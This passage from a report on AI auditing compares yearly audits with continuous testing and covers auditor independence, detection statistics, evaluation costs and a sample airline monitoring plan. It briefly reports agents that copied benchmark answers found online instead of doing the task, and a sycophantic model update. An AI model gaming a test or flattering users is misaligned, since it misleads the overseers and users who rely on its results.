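The levels depend mainly on what the auditor can see and what they must take on trust. More frequent testing alone would not raise an audit from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An outsider who queries an API every hour has current evidence about the model's answers but none about how the company makes decisions. The Illinois audit has some features of AAL-2, because the auditor can examine internal records and controls, but its findings could be a year old when a customer reads them.

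Nobody has yet shown that the parts of the proposed design work together. Its authors have different views, and the paper notes that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim. Some work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

### What a yearly audit does well

An auditor who spends weeks inside a company can find things that continuous test results don't show. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's staff and release records could have learned that expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The Frontier Model Forum describes several such checks. Assessors can rerun a developer's tests, which often reveals errors in the original work, or examine whether a test measures a dangerous skill or only general knowledge of the subject. They can also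 check the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. The forum acknowledges that these reviews describe one point in time and may miss later changes.

Requiring every developer to report by a fixed date each year makes it easier to hold companies to the same standard, because none can wait for a favourable moment and a missing report is obvious. Comparing one year's figures with the next is harder. With the sample sizes in New York's first example, the impact ratio for Black applicants would have to fall from 0.84 to about 0.63 for two audits to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. A large vendor that pools data from many employers could detect much smaller changes.

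New York's rule also tells employers exactly when an audit expires, so they can plan and pay for the next one in advance. If an audit lapsed whenever the provider changed the model, an employer could be breaking the law the same day without having done anything. DLA Piper gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, so a two-month wait for a new audit could cost up to $90,000 for a single continuing violation.

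A law could solve this by allowing a grace period after a change, with closer monitoring in the meantime, or by letting the employer return to the audited version. Because some changes come without notice, the grace period could reasonably start when the employer learns of the change, provided the employer also has a duty to check for changes.

### Whether a permanent auditor can stay independent

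Continuous auditing can weaken an auditor's independence, a risk that a yearly visit largely avoids. An auditor who receives data from a company every day depends on the company to supply it. Over time the auditor and the company's staff may come to work as colleagues, and the auditor may suggest repairs and then have to judge whether they worked. A contract that pays all year is also harder to give up than a fee for one report.

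New York's definition of an independent auditor could be awkward to apply to continuous audits. It excludes anyone who was involved in developing the tool, which might include an auditor who helped to fix it. It also forbids employment and financial ties "at any point during the bias audit", so the ban would be permanent if the audit never ended.

Defenders of continuous auditing can answer that yearly auditors depend on the company too. In New York, the employer or vendor provides the records of past decisions, and in Illinois the developer selects and pays the auditor. A company that prepares for one announced visit may even find it easier to look good than one whose data an auditor sees every day. This is a fair answer to the complaint about data, but it doesn't address the danger that auditor and company become too close.

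A more practical answer is to check the company's data against an independent sample. The auditor can send requests through ordinary customer accounts and then look for them in the company's records. If the records omit 1% of requests at random, an auditor who sends 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A dishonest company would more likely remove embarrassing conversations than random ones, so the auditor should include requests that often produce bad answers. This method tests whether the records are complete, but it can't show whether the company has honestly described its training or its internal use of models.

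In Fraunhofer's method, an outside auditor assesses the evidence and a different body decides on the certificate, so the auditor has less to gain from being lenient or to fear from being strict. For frontier companies, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. They would also require a waiting period before anyone moves between the industry and auditing, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

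An oversight body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would check the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. The Comptroller's findings in New York support this idea, because they suggest that some published bias audits were defective and that the city had not noticed. But a supervisor needs enough staff and expertise to repeat some of the auditors' work, and the city's department apparently lacked both.

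Even with these safeguards, an auditor could not rule out deception by a determined company. That would require AAL-4, which is not yet feasible. Rotating the team that does the yearly deep review would be a modest precaution against auditors growing too familiar with the company. The automated monitoring would continue unchanged, so a new team could compare the company's records with a year of monitoring data that it had no part in collecting.

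The same concerns apply to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for a long period. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to host them. They could see a model before its release and talk to the people who built it, which would remove much of the delay in a yearly audit. Their value would depend on who chooses and pays them, which records they can open, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. The pledges are voluntary and don't show that any evaluator has started work. A developer covered by the Illinois law will still need its yearly audit from 2028, and embedded evaluators could do it only if they met the law's conditions on competence and financial interests.

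## What each regime costs and what it covers

An organisation with a limited budget has to decide how often to test, how many questions to ask each time, and how much to spend on people to review answers and records. More frequent tests shorten the delay before anyone notices a change, but smaller tests miss more changes.

### Delay

If a change happens at a random moment, the next test comes half an interval later on average. That is six months with yearly tests and about two weeks with monthly ones. The evaluators may also miss the change in the first round and find it in a later one. Let T be the interval, p the chance that a single round detects the change, and r the time needed to run the test and report the result. The average delay is then

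T × (1/p − 1/2) + r

because the evaluators need 1/p rounds on average, and only half an interval passes before the first of them.

More frequent testing cannot reduce the average delay below r, the time from the start of a test to its reported result. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a complete evaluation. If a test takes two weeks and never misses a problem, the average delay is about four weeks with monthly testing and two and a half with weekly testing. For a yearly audit that takes two months and is published a month later, the average is nine months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

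### Dividing a fixed number of questions

Suppose an evaluator can do 360 question runs a year. In one comparison in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 30 questions were enough to detect a change of 8 points in 80% of attempts. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings, twice each, so one question run produces 12 replies and 360 runs produce 4,320. Assume the evaluator also recorded the original model's answers to all 360 questions at the start.

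The smallest detectable change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Each of twelve monthly rounds of 30 questions can detect a change of 8 points, so a single yearly round of 360 can detect a change of 8/√12 = 2.3 points. The table assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% per test.

| | One yearly round (360 questions) | One monthly round (30 questions) | Four monthly rounds pooled (120 questions) |
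|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change detected in 80% of attempts | 2.3 points | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Chance of detecting a 10-point fall | over 99% | 94% | over 99% |
| Chance of detecting a 4-point fall | over 99% | 29% | 80% |
| Average time from the change to the last question | 6 months | 2 weeks | 3.5 months |

A monthly round signals a change when the measured difference exceeds 5.6 points. The first round after a real fall of 10 points usually detects it, with an average delay of 17 days. The first round after a fall of 4 points usually misses it, although the yearly round would almost certainly detect it. Weekly rounds would have only seven questions each and could reliably detect only changes of about 17 points or more.

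If a 4-point fall lasts, monthly testing gives several chances to detect it, and the formula gives an average delay of about three months. That is shorter than the yearly test's six months, but twelve tests a year carry the 46% chance of a false alarm calculated earlier. To lower that chance to 5%, the evaluator has to use a stricter limit in every round. A single round then has a 74% chance of detecting the 10-point fall and a 7% chance of detecting the 4-point fall. The average delay rises to 26 days for the 10-point fall and to 13 months for the 4-point fall, which is longer than with yearly tests.

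### Pooling the monthly rounds

The evaluator can recover part of the lost sensitivity by averaging the results of several monthly rounds. Four rounds contain 120 questions, enough to detect a 4-point fall 80% of the time. The fourth round after a change takes place, on average, three and a half months after the change. Averaging twelve rounds gives the same sensitivity as the yearly test.

Pooling works this well only if each month has different questions. If the evaluator repeats the same 30 questions and compares the new answers with a single set of old ones, the random variation in the old answers never averages out. Even twelve pooled rounds could then detect only changes of about 5.9 points or more, assuming the old and new answers vary equally.

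The pool should also contain only rounds from after the change. If a 4-point fall happened four months ago, the average over the past twelve months has dropped by only 1.3 points, and the chance of detecting it is 37% instead of 80%. Nobody knows the date of a change in advance, so the evaluator has to try pools of several lengths. A sequential test can control the false-alarm rate across these attempts.

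The yearly test's minimum detectable change of 2.3 points is too optimistic if all 360 questions run in one session, because Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Asking more questions on the same server does not reduce this variation. If its standard deviation is 1.5 points per session, and the baseline and the yearly round each use one session, the smallest detectable change rises to about 6.4 points. Spreading each over twelve sessions would lower it to about 2.9. The twelve sessions could fit within a fortnight, so a yearly test can also reduce the variation this way.

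### What the model calls cost

Short questions are cheap to ask. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) lists September 2025 prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, and $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If each reply uses 200 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the year's 4,320 replies cost about $175 with Opus 4.1 and $1 with Gemini. Even with Opus 4.1, an evaluator could ask all 360 questions every month for $2,100 a year and would no longer have to choose between speed and sensitivity.

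The choice matters more for tests of capable models on difficult tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold per year, but the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold per year because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. If these trends continued, a test that costs $1,000 with today's best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000 with next year's best model, or $100 to $200 with a model next year that only matches today's score.

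The evidence for falling prices is weakest on the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Prices there fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year, but the 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so they may not have fallen.

Agents, which work through many steps and use tools, cost more to test than chat models. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists the cost of testing one agent once on each benchmark, using data from the same project. The last column multiplies the median by 52.

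| Benchmark | Median | Highest | Weekly for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 programming tasks) | $163 | $1,600 | $8,476 |
| GAIA (165 general research tasks) | $140 | $2,829 | $7,280 |
| Online Mind2Web (300 website tasks) | $276 | $1,610 | $14,352 |
| CoreBench Hard (45 scientific tasks) | $66 | $510 | $3,432 |
| TAU-bench Airline (50 customer-service tasks) | $22 | $180 | $1,144 |

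Testing one agent on the whole set costs about $800, so monthly tests cost $9,600 a year and weekly tests cost $41,600. These figures cover only API fees, and for most of the benchmarks they include only one attempt at each task. Five attempts per task would cost five times as much.

Evaluations cost more with larger benchmarks and stronger models. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over the full SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and one over its multimodal version at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. The software around the model also affects the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 between agent configurations. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* projects that a developer or institute that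 wants to evaluate new capabilities thoroughly and promptly will spend perhaps millions of dollars a year.

Evaluators can't reliably predict the total cost from a few tasks. Agents sometimes repeat steps many times before they finish, and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that the costs of a sample of tasks may not reflect those of the full benchmark. It is safer to run the full benchmark once before setting a yearly budget.

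### Smaller tests for agents

Ndzomga proposes cutting costs by keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and agents ranked in nearly the same order as on the full benchmarks.

The smaller sets were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score, especially for agents built on unfamiliar software. This matters for continuous validation because a team often needs to know whether a success rate has fallen below a limit, not whether one agent beats another. Ndzomga therefore recommends small sets for routine rankings, and full benchmarks for the first measurement, for monitoring drift, and after major capability gains.

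Tasks of medium difficulty are still useful for detecting a change in ability. In the usual statistical model, a small change in ability moves the success rate p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), while the random variation is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). The change is therefore easiest to detect at a success rate of 50%, and detecting it at 95% takes about five times as many tasks as at 50%. Kaplan's battery was more precise in percentage points near 95%, but the same change in ability moves the score by fewer points there.

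*EarlyEval* also reduces the cost, by predicting from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed and ending the run early. Across three benchmarks, this used far fewer tokens and largely preserved the agents' success rates. It may be less suitable for finding new faults, because a bug like the one that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning could leave the first steps normal and spoil the later ones.

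### Human labels, staff and audit fees

Human review costs much more per item than automatic scoring. ContextQA's *real cost of ai agent evaluation*, a blog post by a testing vendor, repeats an estimate from the magazine CIO of $5 to $50 per item for a person and a fraction of a cent for a language model. The estimate is wide and weakly supported. In the earlier betting example, a monitor needed about 145 labelled cases to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. Having people label those cases would cost $725 to $7,250, and even the lower figure is more than the cost of a year of monthly questions.

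Before the leaderboard project had common software, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. A benchmark suite also needs maintenance. When OpenAI removed an option from the interface for two of its models, several of the project's agents stopped working. A team that looked only at scores might have mistaken this for a decline in the models.

Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, that involving people raises the cost further, and that qualified experts are hard to hire. They did not put prices on these problems.

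Independent audit fees are the largest unknown. Illinois's yearly audits of large developers don't start until 2028, so they provide no prices yet. The CPA Practice Advisor column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that nobody knows who will perform them. Reliable cost figures are also missing for New York bias audits and for the staff who investigate alarms, so nobody can yet say whether continuous testing costs more in total than a yearly audit.

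### What each regime examines

The table compares the regimes by what they can detect. "Internal use" means an organisation's own use of AI, including models it has not released.

| Regime | Input shift | Model change | New failure types | Rare severe harm | Internal use | Company practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fixed suite | No | Yes, but late | No | Only with special tasks | No | No |
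| Monthly fixed questions | No | Yes, if large or lasting | No | No | No | No |
| Low-cost API test | No | Yes, but not its meaning | No | No | No | No |
| Labelled live cases | Yes | Yes, if it affects users | Some, if reviewers look for them | No, too few cases | No | No |
| Replay before release | Partly | Yes, before release | Some | No | Only if staff tasks are included | No |
| Risk testbed | No | Yes, for the tested ability | No | Yes, for the tested harm | Only with access to internal models | No |
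| Audit with inside access | From records | From records | Some | Partly, through safeguards | Yes | Yes |

Asking fixed questions more often improves coverage only in the "model change" column. To find a new kind of failure, someone has to read recent answers without a fixed list of things to check.

Only the audit covers company practices, and its scope depends on its terms. New York's bias audit examines selection rates and little else. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the Illinois audit relatively modest because it checks compliance and not the model itself.

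Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can cause harm even if a company never releases it. Outsiders can't query such a model through a public API. Internal use is also hard to monitor at companies that only buy AI. Rao and colleagues note that employees sometimes use AI services on personal accounts, which their employer's tests and records don't cover.

### How repeated use spoils a test

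When an evaluator tests a model hosted by its provider, the provider receives the questions. The contract determines whether the provider may train on them. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the provider could write its own answers. A monthly suite sends the provider questions twelve times a year, compared with once for a yearly suite.

Agents with internet access can also look for the answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the agents' logs and found that some had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face and copied the answer instead of doing the task. Leaked test data in one agent's software also invalidated that agent's results on the airline benchmark. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs.

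Even if no questions leak, a test can lose its value when a team keeps tuning its product to the score. Suppose a team tries twelve equally good versions of its system prompt on the same 30 questions. As in the earlier example, each version's score has a standard deviation of about 2 points due to chance, so the highest of the twelve scores will on average be about 3.3 points above that version's true level. The team adopts that version and reports an improvement that users won't notice. With all 360 questions, the false gain would be about one point.

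Teams can protect a test by keeping some questions hidden from the developers. Developers use the visible questions as often as they like, and someone outside the development team runs the hidden ones once or twice a year. If the score on the visible questions rises while the score on the hidden ones stays the same, the team has probably tuned the product to the visible questions.

A product may score lower on a new sealed set because the questions are harder. Evaluators can help correct for this by also testing an open-weight model that they have kept unchanged. Suppose the current product scores 90% on the old questions and 82% on the new ones, while the unchanged model scores 70% and 68%. The product's score is 8 points lower on the new questions and the unchanged model's is 2 points lower, so leakage or tuning may account for about 6 points of the product's drop. This is an estimate,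 because new questions may be harder for one model than for another.

### Preparing for a known date

A fixed yearly audit date gives the company time to prepare. It could install a stricter safety filter shortly before the audit and remove it afterwards, or postpone a risky release until the auditor has left. Some preparation is useful, as when an employer fixes a biased tool before the audit and keeps the fix.

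Unannounced tests make temporary preparation much less effective. Suppose a company uses a strict filter for the two months around the audit and a weaker one for the other ten. A test on the audit date would miss the weaker filter, while a test on a random date would have an 83% chance of encountering it. With four independently chosen random dates, the chance that at least one test would encounter it rises to 99.9%. The tester should use ordinary customer accounts, or the company could recognise the requests.

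Records are harder to improve at the last minute than a live system. New York's bias audits normally use past hiring decisions, which an employer can't change in the week before the auditor arrives. The employer may still have some choice over which period the data cover, but an auditor can reduce this problem by choosing the dates. Brundage and colleagues recommend more generally that auditors define their own measures instead of checking only those the company selected.

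### A yearly plan for one deployer

An airline might use a customer-service assistant that runs on a served model, answers questions from company documents and can change bookings. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) of the consultancy Thoughtworks recommend that such companies rerun tests of their prompts continuously and after every model change. They also advise testing on the company's own kind of task, because a high benchmark score doesn't show that a model will follow the company's rules.

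The plan makes these assumptions:

- Each reply uses 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At the 2025 price of Claude Opus 4.1, that costs 8.25 cents.
- The airline's questions are as sensitive as Kaplan's, and it also asks each one twice in six wordings.
- A person's review costs $5 to $50 per conversation.
- A staff day costs $600. The set-up takes 15 days, and running the tests takes one day a week.
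- The airline runs the full set of working questions three times a year, once for a planned change of model and twice after alarms.

| When | What the airline does | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Records answers to 360 working questions and 120 sealed ones | $475 |
| Every hour | Runs a low-cost test on the model's API | $2 |
| Every month | Asks 30 of the working questions | $356 |
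| Every month | Has people review 100 random conversations | $6,000 to $60,000 |
| Every quarter and with each full run | Tests the assistant on 50 booking tasks | $154 to $1,260 |
| After an alarm or a change of model | Asks all 360 working questions | $1,069 |
| Once a year | Asks the 120 sealed questions | $119 |
| Once a year | Has an outsider examine records and practices | Unknown |
| All year | Pays staff to set up and run the tests | $40,200 |

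Without the outside examination, the total is about $48,000 to $104,000. Automatic scoring adds at most $245. All model calls together make up 3% to 5% of the total, and most of the rest pays for people.

The questions go through the complete product, so they also test the airline's own prompts and documents. On average, the monthly rounds would detect a 10-point fall after about 17 days. Pooling four rounds would usually detect a 4-point fall a few months after it happened. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monthly rounds would cause a false alarm about every 20 months, which the airline can accept because the full run that follows costs only $356. An alarm from the API test also leads to a full run. If the full run confirms a fall, the airline returns to the earlier version of the model or, if the provider has retired it, passes the affected requests to staff.

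The reviewed conversations cover what fixed questions can't, such as passengers starting to ask harder questions. With 100 reviews a month, the airline would need at least about six weeks to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. Reviewers should also note any problem that isn't on their list, so someone can write a test for it. Automatic surveys can't replace this random sample. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that most people ignore such surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy.

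The booking tasks can reveal only large drops in performance. If the assistant normally completes 80% of them, the smallest drop that comparing two runs of 50 tasks can reliably detect is about 22 percentage points. The tasks are still worth running because staff can read what the assistant did. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that used the wrong credit card to book a flight, so the scoring should check the payment as well as the booking.

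Testing gives the airline little protection against rare, severe errors. If the reviewers find no case of a particular error in a year's 1,200 conversations, it could still occur in as many as 0.25% of conversations. The airline therefore needs a safeguard that works without detecting the error, such as staff approval for large refunds. It also can't inspect the model's developer, so it has to read the developer's published risk reports and, from 2028, the Illinois audit if the law covers that developer.

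The best time for the outside examination is a few months before the airline renews its contract with the provider, when the findings can still influence the terms. The examiner should choose which records to review and check whether staff responded to earlier alarms.

Testing less often is a poor way for the airline to save money. Asking the 30 questions every quarter instead of every month would save about $240 a year in model calls. Halving the number of reviewed conversations would save $3,000 to $30,000, but detecting a doubling of the error rate would then take about three months instead of six weeks.
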